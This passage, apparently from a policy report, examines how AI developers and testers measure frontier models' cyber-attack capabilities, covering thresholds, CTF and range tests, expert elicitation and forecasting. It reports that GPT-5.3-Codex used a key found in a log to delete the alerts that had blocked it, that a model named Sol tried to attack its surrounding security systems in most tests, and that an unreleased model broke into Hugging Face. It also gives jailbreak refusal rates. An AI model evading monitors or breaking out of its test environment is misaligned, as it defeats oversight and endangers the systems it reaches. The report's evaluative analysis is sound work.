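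Anthropic's entry describes a capability that needed more study, although the Forum lists it alongside the others as a threshold. The wording comes from version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which required no safeguards for cyber operations and so set no threshold for a cyber score. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, earlier versions of the policy did pair capability levels with required protections, and Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put the protections in place in time. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026 and had revised the new one four times by July. The main sections of version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cover a safety roadmap and risk reports, and notes on the old safety levels appear in an appendix. The 2025 wording is therefore a poor guide to what Anthropic now promises.

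OpenAI may soon change its wording. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. But OpenAI still applied the Critical label to a specialist model called GPT-6 Cyber in November, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*.

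### The tests

Nobody can test directly whether a model would cause a disaster, so developers use proxies. OpenAI examined past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to do damage at scale or avoid discovery. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) pairs each skill with a test: professional-level CTFs for finding exploits, an in-house cyber range for automation, and CVE-Bench for consistency.

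The scoring rules affect what each test can show. On the cyber range, a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 trials. A model that succeeded 10 per cent of the time would have an 81 per cent chance of passing (1 − 0.9¹⁶). That rule makes sense for testing whether a model can ever complete the attack, but it reveals little about reliability. OpenAI measures reliability on CVE-Bench, using flaws in web applications that its experts consider relatively straightforward. None of the tests in this set therefore checks whether a model can consistently carry out a long, difficult attack.

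The choice of scenarios also affects the result. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the range's 15 scenarios, compared with 9 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released three months earlier. OpenAI had added four of those scenarios for this release, and on the 11 older ones, the newer model passed 10 and the older model passed 9. Most of the improvement came from two of the new scenarios, in which GPT-5.3-Codex reverse-engineered a modified program and got around a firewall. Those are real advances, and harder tasks are the right way to detect them, but the size of the measured improvement depended on OpenAI's decision to add those scenarios.

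OpenAI also had to decide what counted as a success. In a scenario about evading detection software, GPT-5.3-Codex set off too many alerts and the system blocked it from finishing. It then found a key in a log file, used it to delete the alerts and captured the flag. OpenAI treated the exposed key as an oversight in its own set-up and fixed it, and the model's final result was a fail. That is a reasonable way to test the intended skill, but the result leaves out that the model would have broken into a company that had made the same mistake.

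### The inability argument

For most of the period before 2026, developers argued that their models were safe because they weren't capable enough to do serious damage. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues set out this argument in full for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Engineers already write them for nuclear plants and aircraft.

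The template begins with the easiest ways in which a model could help cause unacceptable harm. Each consists of an attacker, a type of attack and a target, such as a technically able non-expert who uses the model to find flaws in critical infrastructure. If the model can't help with the easy cases, it probably can't help with harder ones. The developer then chooses proxy tasks for each case, such as a set of CTFs, and shows that the model doesn't bring that person up to the level of the next tier of attacker, a "cybersecurity apprentice". In its simplest form, the argument runs:

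1. A model that could do the dangerous thing would pass the proxy tasks.
2. This model fails the proxy tasks.
3. Therefore this model can't do the dangerous thing.

The logic is valid, so any dispute is about the premises. Goemans and colleagues ask developers to write down "defeaters", specific reasons why the evidence might not support a claim. For example, the tasks may be poor proxies for real attacks, or the model may have failed because the tester gave it bad tools. Nobody can write a proxy for an attack that nobody has thought of, so for new types of attack the template relies on monitoring after release and a promise to revise the safety case if something unexpected turns up.

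In its version of the first premise, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) calls excelling on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for High. This rule is open to challenge because a model can meet the written threshold in either of two ways, one of which is automating the discovery and exploitation of important flaws. A model that did only that would meet the threshold, but it would not be rated High if it failed the cyber range. OpenAI justifies the rule by saying that past severe attacks needed all three skills, but the attackers in those cases didn't need to get every skill from one model. An experienced team could use a model for exploits and run the rest of the operation itself.

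Once a model passes the proxy tests, the inability argument no longer gives a reason to believe that the model isn't dangerous. The model may still be unable to carry out real attacks, which are harder than the tests. The developer can build harder proxies and hope that the model fails them, or it can argue from something other than inability. Goemans and colleagues name two alternatives: control, meaning that safeguards prevent a capable model from causing harm, and trustworthiness, meaning that the model would behave well even without safeguards.

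### OpenAI's record from GPT-5 to High

OpenAI went through this change in about six months. Its models' scores on its internal CTF test rose from 27 per cent for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 per cent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November.

| Date | Model | OpenAI's cyber verdict | Main reason or result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Not High | 27% on CTFs |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Not High | 76% on CTFs, still short of the mark; not consistent enough on CVE-Bench |
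| December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | Not High | Lacked operational consistency |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High | Passed all three tests, so OpenAI couldn't rule High out |
| August 2026 | Astra, in development | Critical not ruled out | Internal tests and expert assessments |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical | Further tests and expert assessments |

Part of the rise from 27 to 76 per cent came from compaction, which lets a model keep working after it has filled its context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. OpenAI let GPT-5.1-Codex-Max use up to ten such windows. The same system card includes results from Irregular, the outside testing firm formerly called Pattern Labs, which had little time to experiment with compaction and saw no improvement. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 26 of Irregular's 41 challenges, while the older GPT-5 solved 29. OpenAI's higher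 figure is probably the better guide to what the model could do, because an attacker could also use compaction, but the two suites also contained different tasks.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reviewed the evidence in November and advised against a High rating. It also recommended harder tests and asked whether the framework missed routes to harm beyond the two it covers. OpenAI's management can accept or reject the group's advice, with oversight from a committee of the board. OpenAI called its next model, GPT-5.2-Codex, "very capable" at cyber tasks but rated it below High too.

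The cards for these models give no numerical pass marks, though readers can narrow them down. The CTF mark must have been above 76 per cent in November. On CVE-Bench, the test that OpenAI linked to consistency, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87 per cent and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90. OpenAI said that only the newer model had the required consistency. If OpenAI judged consistency by CVE-Bench alone, the pass mark lay between those two scores. With 34 applications and three attempts at each, the difference is about three successes in 102 attempts, which could well be luck. OpenAI may have given more weight to the cyber range, where the gap was wider, but it didn't explain how it combined the results.

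GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold, but was acting as a precaution because it could no longer rule this out. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful in public, calling it "our first model that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026).

Irregular's results support the more cautious statement. GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI hadn't rated High, in any of Irregular's three categories of challenge, although Irregular ran the two models with different software. GPT-5.3-Codex also failed every task in CyScenarioBench, a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes High as "a conservative deployment posture". So the February rating is weak evidence that the model had reached the written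 threshold, but much better evidence that OpenAI's existing tests could no longer rule that out.

### Safeguards and publication

A High rating requires OpenAI to put strong security and protection against misuse in place before release. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, tracked suspicious accounts and required identity checks from people who often used the riskier functions. The published card only summarises OpenAI's internal report on these measures, because some details could help attackers.

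By the time of Astra, OpenAI's case for release rested on control and trustworthiness. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, which are attempts to talk a model out of its refusals, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would still have about an even chance of getting past Astra's refusals within eight tries. This isn't the chance of a successful attack, because the attacker would also face other filters and account monitoring. A developer that relies on control therefore needs evidence about all the layers together.

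To test trustworthiness, OpenAI gave both models very hard exploit tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried to in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI later added a caution to Astra's system card that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

A Critical rating is supposed to have stronger consequences. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, that it couldn't rule out Critical for Astra, and it paused the internal work that didn't yet meet its new security controls. Smaller training runs continued while the largest planned one stayed on hold, according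 to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI, which had also written the rule and decided when it applied, judged its safeguards sufficient on 1 September and released Astra two days later.

### Do the reports justify their verdicts?

In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent critic of AI companies' safety practices, argued that developers' reports mostly failed to support their conclusions. His main complaint was that companies published strong scores and declared the model safe without explaining how the scores supported that conclusion. OpenAI, for example, said that its models did not succeed often enough on professional-level CTFs to be dangerous, but its Deep Research system had scored 70 per cent on them, and OpenAI didn't say what score it would consider dangerous. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 did better on all three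 of its cyber ranges than an earlier model that had already passed two of them, and still ruled out dangerous capability. Google DeepMind's low scores did suggest safety, but it too didn't say what result would change its conclusion.

Raw scores like Deep Research's 70 per cent also need explaining. A few months later, GPT-5 scored 27 per cent on what OpenAI still called professional CTFs. OpenAI had rebuilt the test in July 2025, adding newer challenges and removing trivial ones, so the lower score doesn't mean that GPT-5 was worse at hacking.

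The developers' best reply is that no formula can honestly turn test results into a verdict. The Frontier Model Forum says it remains unclear which combination of evidence shows that a model has crossed a cyber threshold, and recommends judging all the evidence together. Goemans and colleagues similarly argue that tying test scores to a numerical risk limit would suggest a precision that nobody has. Developers can add that when they're unsure, they can apply the safeguards anyway, as OpenAI did in February 2026. These are good reasons not to let a single score decide the verdict, but they aren't reasons to withhold the pass marks a developer already uses or how much weight it gave them.

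OpenAI has since addressed much of the criticism. Its cards from November 2025 onwards name the skills it considers necessary, pair each with a test and list that test's weaknesses. The February 2026 card also explains why GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short and gives a pass or fail for each range scenario, which lets outsiders check how much the new scenarios contributed. But it doesn't give the pass marks or explain how OpenAI would weigh conflicting results, such as Irregular's. *Path to Astra* sets out the two written conditions for Critical and describes what the model did, but doesn't specify how many hardened systems would count as "many".

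Stein-Perlman also wanted stronger accountability, which he accepted would burden developers more than better explanations would. Anthropic's current policy moves toward this, with sections on how to select external reviewers for its risk reports and what access to give them. Reviewers with enough access could check the developer's reasoning against unpublished results, which someone reading only the system card cannot do.

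## What can structured expert judgement add, and how reliable is it?

A system card may report that a model solved 76 per cent of a set of hacking exercises. But a developer deciding whether to release that model, or a government deciding whether to warn its hospitals, needs to know how much more often attacks will succeed and how much damage they will do. Google DeepMind's threshold, for instance, depends on expected harm, which is a probability multiplied by a loss. Records of past attacks rarely supply either figure, because criminals don't publish their failures and victims often hide their losses. Anyone who wants an estimate therefore has to rely heavily on the judgement of specialists.

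Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for collecting experts' judgements as numbers. Other industries use it to estimate the likelihood of accidents with too few past cases to count, such as failures at nuclear power plants. In 2025 the research organisation SaferAI published two attempts to apply it to AI-assisted cyberattacks. The resulting numbers are too uncertain to base a decision on, but the studies show which assumptions are needed to estimate the amount of crime from a test score.

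### How the procedure works

An informal panel tends to drift towards whoever speaks first or sounds most confident. Structured procedures try to prevent this by having people commit to an answer before they hear anyone else's. The usual steps are:

1. The organisers choose the experts and write down the scenario, including who attacks, how well the victim defends itself and what counts as success.
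2. Each expert reads the same material and makes a private estimate, with reasons.
3. The experts see one another's estimates and discuss the differences with a moderator.
4. Each expert makes a revised estimate.
5. The organisers combine the revised estimates mathematically.

The best-known form of structured expert judgement is Delphi, in which experts answer in rounds and see the group's answers between rounds, traditionally without knowing who gave which. The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a modified Delphi with an open discussion between rounds. Experts use the discussion to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and they don't have to agree at the end.

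In the full form of IDEA, experts give four numbers per question: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the first two. Two experts who both say "60 per cent" may differ greatly in how uncertain they are, for example if only one would accept anything from 25 to 90.

### From five puzzles to a probability

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, ran a pilot to turn results on Cybench's contest puzzles into a probability. In their scenario, criminals send targeted emails to staff at a large American company, install malware and steal data or money. The expert panel estimated only the chance that the criminals succeed in making and deploying the malware once the emails have worked. The organisers told the panel that this chance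 was 25 per cent without AI, a figure from professional forecasters in another study.

The experts then looked at five Cybench puzzles in order of difficulty. For each, they estimated the gang's chance of success if that puzzle were the hardest one its AI could solve. They had fifteen minutes per puzzle: seven and a half to read and make a first estimate, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise.

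Murray and colleagues concluded that models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, raised the gang's chance from 25 per cent to between 30 and 35 per cent. A model that saturated Cybench would raise it to between 40 and 65 per cent. The second range is wide mainly because the organisers had split the panel into two groups, which reached different views. The table shows each group's average revised estimate, calculated from the individual answers in the paper.

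| Hardest puzzle the AI can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

Group A reasoned that many gangs have limited technical skill, so an AI that solves hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that puzzles are isolated problems, while real malware development involves many connected ones, and that few criminals know how to use an AI well. The question stipulated what the AI could do, so the groups disagreed about how well puzzle-solving predicts an AI's usefulness to criminals. Murray and colleagues point out that higher scores on more puzzles wouldn't settle this, and they recommend uplift trials instead.

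The procedure may have widened the gap, however, because each group heard only its own arguments. On the last three puzzles Group A had three members and Group B had two, so one persuasive person could have produced much of the difference. Discussion seems to have helped one member of Group B, who first put the chance at 75 per cent for the easiest puzzle and then cut it to 30, apparently after correcting a misunderstanding. It may have hurt on the fourth puzzle, where a member of Group A went from 40 to 55 per cent after talking to colleagues who had said 55 and 60. The answers alone don't show whether that member learned something or simply conformed.

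### How probabilities and errors multiply

Making malware is only part of an attack. To estimate the chance that a whole attack succeeds, analysts divide it into stages and multiply:

P(attack) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × P(stage 3, given stages 1 and 2) × …

A hypothetical attack has four stages: getting in, running malicious code, gaining administrator rights and stealing the data. If the stages' chances of success are 0.6, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4, the whole attack succeeds 8.4 per cent of the time. If AI raised the first two chances to 0.7 and 0.6, the attack would succeed 11.8 per cent of the time. That is a rise of only 3.4 percentage points, but it means 40 per cent more successes. A gang that made 200 attempts a year would go from about 17 successful attacks to about 24.

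Errors multiply in the same way. If the experts overestimate each of the four stages by a tenth, their answer for the whole attack will be 46 per cent too high (1.1⁴ = 1.46). With nine stages, it will be more than double the true value. Independent errors partly cancel out, so nine of about a tenth each would typically put the result out by around 30 per cent. A panel's overall estimate can therefore be useful despite a good deal of independent error, but not if the experts overrate or underrate AI's usefulness at every stage.

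It also matters that experts estimate each stage's success rate given success at the earlier stages. Suppose an attack has four stages, each of which works 90 per cent of the time against careless companies and 30 per cent of the time against careful ones. If half of all companies are careless, each stage works 60 per cent of the time on average, and multiplying the four averages gives a success rate of 13 per cent. The true rate is 33 per cent, because an attacker who gets through the first stage is probably inside a careless company, where the remaining stages are easy too. Experts who forget this will underestimate the danger even if all their averages are right.

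### A full model of a ransomware attack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) is a larger study that uses this kind of chain to model nine scenarios, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. It calculates the expected yearly damage in each scenario by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. It takes the stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics.

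Human experts worked on only one scenario. In it, a gang of about ten people breaks into a small or medium-sized company through a known flaw in an internet-facing system, steals its data, encrypts its machines and demands a ransom. Nine of the tactics in this attack have a real chance of failing. The table gives the baseline chance of success for each of the nine, meaning the chance for a gang with no useful AI.

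| Stage | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access (getting in) | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Execution (running malicious code) | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Privilege escalation (gaining administrator rights) | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Discovery (mapping the network) | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Lateral movement (reaching other machines) | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Collection (gathering the data) | 75% | 90% | 95% |
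| Command and control (keeping contact) | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Exfiltration (sending the data out) | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Impact (encrypting the systems) | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| All nine multiplied | 0.1% | 6.4% | 43% |

The extremes in the last row are not a realistic range, because nine estimates are unlikely to all be that wrong in the same direction. But they show that the 6.4 per cent figure means little without the uncertainty around it.

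The 60 per cent success rate for initial access applies to a gang that has already found a company with a suitable flaw. Murray and colleagues set this baseline themselves, and one specialist reviewed the model. They found no statistics on how often such exploits work, so the figure is an informed guess. The number of gangs is also an informed guess. They assumed that 700 groups and individuals rent ransomware from larger criminal organisations, then applied assumed or borrowed percentages for size, choice of victim, method of extortion and way in. This left ten gangs, with a plausible range from one to 40. At 200 attempts each, those ten would carry out about 128 successful attacks a year.

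Murray and colleagues asked 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate what AI would change, and nine took part. The experts saw tasks of rising difficulty from Cybench and from BountyBench, a set of real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. They then estimated each part of the attack again, assuming the gang's AI could solve every task up to a given level of difficulty. Each expert made 50 estimates, covering ten quantities at five levels of difficulty, and revised them after an online discussion.

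Because of that workload, the human panel covered only one scenario. Murray and colleagues also had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented specialists, including a malware analyst and a network defender, for all nine scenarios. In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs were up to 70 per cent lower. The human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was as much as ten or more times larger than the simulated panel's. The finding that AI raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios therefore depends mostly on simulated estimates that are probably too low. The two apparent decreases are partly artefacts, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline did, which lowered the averages.

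### Where the experts disagreed

The nine human experts broadly agreed about initial access. They thought an AI limited to the easier tasks would hardly help an already competent gang, but an AI that could exploit the harder flaws might raise the gang's chance of getting in to nearly 100 per cent.

The experts disagreed much more about lateral movement. Some argued that an AI capable of hours of trial and error could save a gang a lot of skilled work. Others replied that trial and error sets off alarms, and that the AI was unlikely to outdo good human attackers. They also disagreed widely on whether an AI that is good at code would be any better at persuading a victim to pay. Several felt they could infer almost nothing about negotiation from hacking tasks.

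Some of the panel's most useful objections were unrelated to technical skill, and further testing would not have produced them. To join the ransomware group LockBit, a newcomer had to pay a deposit of one bitcoin, and victims are more likely to take a threat seriously if it comes from a gang they have heard of. AI removes neither obstacle. More automation would let a gang attack more often, but the gang might choose not to, for fear of drawing attention.

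The panel disagreed far more about quantities (gangs, attempts, dollars) than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100 per cent. A few very high answers therefore pulled the average estimate of total risk above the range that contained the middle half of the results. A reader who saw only the average would overestimate the typical result.

Experts did not reliably give wider ranges when their best guess was far from the group's average. Murray and colleagues found that the correlation between the two ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with an average of 0.38. An outlier isn't necessarily wrong, and the whole panel could be far from the truth. But an expert whose estimate is far from those of eight equally informed colleagues, and who is still very sure of it, has either special knowledge or too much confidence, and the organisers cannot tell which.

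### Updating the estimates

Expert estimates can become outdated as new test results and attacks appear. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, University of California, Berkeley, January 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to keep them current. A Bayesian network is a diagram whose nodes are uncertain quantities, such as the quality of AI-written malware, and whose arrows show which quantities influence which. Each node holds a set of probabilities, and when evidence changes one node, a program recalculates the rest. The December study already used a simple network of this kind to combine its stages.

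Analysts can enter expert opinion into the network as if it were a small set of past observations. In another invented example, an expert puts the chance of initial access at 60 per cent, and the analysts treat this as equal to ten observed attempts with six successes. Defenders then record ten real attempts, of which two succeed. The updated estimate is (6 + 2) / (10 + 10), or 40 per cent. If the analysts had given the expert's opinion the weight of 100 attempts, the same evidence would have lowered the estimate only to 56 per cent. The analysts have to choose this weight, and their choice can affect the estimate more than the data do.

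Jackson and colleagues also see networks as a remedy for yes-or-no capability thresholds, under which a model just below the line counts as safe and one just above it as dangerous. With probabilities, a developer could see that it was approaching a limit and work out which safeguard would reduce the risk most. They concede that a network needs constant upkeep, that data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce, and that companies may exaggerate threats in industry reports to sell products. They suggest testing a network by giving it only the data from before a known AI-assisted campaign and checking whether it would have predicted the attack. That would be a good test, though a few famous campaigns would provide little evidence on whether a 5 per cent estimate should have been 10 per cent. People would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

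### Anchors, panels and interests

People who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay close to it, a bias known as anchoring. Both SaferAI studies gave their experts a baseline. In the pilot, Group B started from 25 per cent and none of its revised estimates went above 38 per cent, even for an AI that could solve the hardest of the five puzzles. The order of the puzzles, by contrast, pushed estimates up. Some participants told Murray and colleagues that they felt drawn to raise their estimate with each puzzle, because the puzzles got harder. Organisers could measure both effects by giving some experts a different baseline and others the puzzles in random order, but they would need far more participants.

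The choice of benchmark also anchors the panel by focusing its attention on particular skills, which were technical in both studies. An expert who spends an afternoon reading about software flaws may overestimate how much those flaws matter compared with money, nerve and contacts.

Small panels make these problems worse. Of the twenty people invited to the pilot, eleven accepted and seven answered every question, but the organisers discarded the answers of two who had misread the question. With five people left, one expert moving from 38 to 75 per cent would raise the average by more than seven points. In the December study, about four in five of those approached did not take part. The nine who did may have been more interested in AI risk than their colleagues, or had more free time.

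Few people know both AI and cybersecurity well, and many of those work for organisations with a stake in the answer. None of the pilot's nine named participants worked for a leading AI developer, but one worked for Pattern Labs (now Irregular), which has developers as clients, two for AISI, which needs developers' cooperation, and two for Cisco, which sells security products. The two from Cisco were Lukošiūtė and Swanda, the critics of capability tests, so the panel included sceptics. Another participant co-authored the paper. These interests wouldn't all bias answers in the same direction, and nothing in the results suggests that anyone let them influence an answer. But the published estimates are anonymous, so readers can't check whether answers varied by employer.

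New models also quickly make the estimates out of date. The December study based its picture of current AI on a model that had solved 55 per cent of the Cybench tasks it attempted, but by the end of that month the record was 82 per cent. The experts tied their answers to levels of difficulty instead of named models, which helps somewhat because a reader can use the estimate for a higher level when a stronger model appears. But the scale ends at the hardest task. Once Mythos Preview had essentially saturated Cybench in 2026, the relevant estimate became the pilot's 40 to 65 per cent, which would stay the same for every stronger model.

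### Forecasts that can now be scored

Nobody can yet check those estimates of 40 to 65 per cent, because nobody counts how often gangs try to make malware and fail. Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to check, and two from around the start of 2025 covered Cybench.

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) surveyed 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. It was much larger than the SaferAI panels but much less structured, since every question was optional. The median forecast for the best Cybench score at the end of 2025 was 62 per cent, but the actual score was 82 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Of the benchmarks Epoch AI compared, this was the one where the forecast was clearly wrong. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the same respondents predicted 40 per cent and the result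 was 40.7 per cent.

The other forecast used statistics instead of opinions. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) projected how highly users would rate future chatbots in head-to-head comparisons, then predicted Cybench scores from those ratings. For January 2026 they predicted 55 per cent with a basic scaffold and 66 per cent with the best publicly known ones. Both predictions were too low, by 27 and 16 points, although the method's typical error on past results from general benchmarks had been about 10 points. They expected models to reach 90 per cent around December 2026, with a 95 per cent interval starting in April 2026, but Mythos Preview had essentially saturated the test by June.

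Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecast might be too conservative, because it left out the gains from letting models reason for longer before they answer. They also noted that few people had put much effort into getting good results on Cybench. A forecast extrapolated from those results predicts only what models will score with similarly little effort. Specialists with direct access to the models have also underestimated them, as when AISI expected its Zero Energy cyber range to remain unsolved for longer than it did.

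Forecasts of AI are sometimes too high. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, predicted that models would score 85 per cent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in software. AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, reported in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that the best score was 74.5 per cent. The organisers of the 2025 survey judged its combined forecasts about right on benchmarks overall, in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The two Cybench misses are also little more than one observation, since they concern the same test in the same year and share a cause if models improved faster at hacking than at other things. They justify treating a cyber forecast from that period as more likely too low than too high, but they don't show how much to adjust the next one.

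## How do government institutes and paid testers work, and how independent are they?

Government institutes and paid testers run the models themselves, while expert panels and forecasters mostly work from other people's scores. The testing often happens before release and with the safeguards off, on tasks that have never appeared online. Their results are therefore some of the best evidence on the newest models. But neither the British nor the American institute can compel a developer to share a model, so most of what they learn depends on the cooperation of the companies they are checking.

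### How testers get access

Britain's AISI, founded in November 2023, relies on voluntary agreements with developers. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) described the results of the first such agreement as varied.

The American equivalent is a small office in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by November 2026 was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, by which time it had completed more than 40 evaluations. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the newer agreements cover testing before and after release, some of it in classified settings. Developers often supply versions with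 the safeguards reduced or removed.

Irregular is a private company, so its access depends on its agreements with each developer. In *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, it calls itself a trusted partner to developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It also works with governments.

Anyone can download and run open-weight models, so testers don't need permission to test them. In July 2026 AISI published its first comparison of open-weight models with the best closed models. The strongest open-weight model it had tested, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

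### Private tasks and simulated networks

AISI's narrow tasks are self-contained exercises in skills such as reverse engineering and attacking web applications. Its early cyber ranges were small, undefended company networks. The agent started with a foothold in the network, and AISI had arranged the flaws into a route to the goal.

AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, has no such route. AISI spent five months on it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The American security company SpecterOps helped build the network, and Britain's NCSC helped review its security design. Its defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic and a separate workstation for administrators, according to Help Net Security. The agent starts with a network connection but no password, and has to gain control of the systems in the research division.

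Keeping tasks private prevents answers from leaking into training data (contamination). But outsiders then can't check whether a task is fair, or whether a failure was due to the model's limits or a mistake by the tester.

### Time horizons

AISI also uses its narrow tasks to track progress by estimating a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that the model completes at a chosen success rate. Testers estimate how long an expert would need for each task, run the model on all the tasks, and fit a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses the chosen rate, which is 80 per cent in AISI's main results.

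The usual curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of time:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log₂ t))

Here t is the expert's time in minutes, a reflects the model's overall ability, and b is how sharply success falls each time the task doubles in length. The logarithm makes the step from 5 minutes to 10 count the same as the step from 5 hours to 10. Setting P to 0.8 gives:

80% horizon = 2^((a − ln 4) / b)

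In an invented example with a = 4.2 and b = 0.7, the model succeeds half the time on tasks of 64 minutes, but 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. A horizon therefore means little without its success rate. Sixteen minutes also happens to be the 80 per cent horizon that AISI estimated for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

AISI measures the pace of progress by fitting an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date. A horizon that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. One estimate for comparison comes from Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm that ran its own cyber study with ten security professionals, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI calculated another, for general software tasks, from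 the results of METR, the non-profit whose method Lyptus followed.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, made in November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, made in February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| METR's software tasks, since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

In two years, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about two hours at the slower of AISI's two estimated rates and about nine hours at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI said it was unclear whether they marked a new trend or a one-off jump.

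The February estimate doesn't depend heavily on any one model. Leaving one out gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The estimate is more vulnerable to errors in the human times, because AISI timed people on just over a third of its tasks and used experts' guesses for the rest. If those guesses were all too long by the same proportion, every horizon would be too long but the doubling time would not change. But if they were too long only for the longest tasks, for which AISI has few human timings, progress would look faster than it was.

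The method breaks down once a model solves even the longest tasks, because estimating where the success rate falls requires some failures. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest being 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 always solved five, and always solved the sixth once AISI lifted its token cap. A model that becomes unreliable at 15 hours would get the same results on these tasks as one that could work for a month. If a model never fails, a longer estimated horizon always fits the data better, so the estimate grows without limit.

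AISI delays this problem by capping models at 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of what it allows on its ranges, which makes them fail more often. Without the cap, AISI can't calculate horizons for the latest models. The cap also keeps conditions the same for old and new models, but newer models gain more from extra tokens, so the trend probably understates how fast the abilities available to a well-funded attacker are growing. Longer tasks would be a better remedy, but timing three experts on one 40-hour task would take 120 hours of skilled work.

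### One test for several developers

Most scores in system cards can't be compared between companies, because each company runs its own tests in its own way. CyScenarioBench is a useful exception, because Irregular runs it on several developers' models. According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, the company takes real incidents, works out what the attackers had to decide, maps the possible routes and their preconditions, and then builds a new network around them. Some scenarios include simulated employees the model can try to deceive, or meeting recordings it has to extract a password from.

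| Model | Developer | Runs completed | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 59% | Irregular |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 36.7% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 29.2% | Anthropic |
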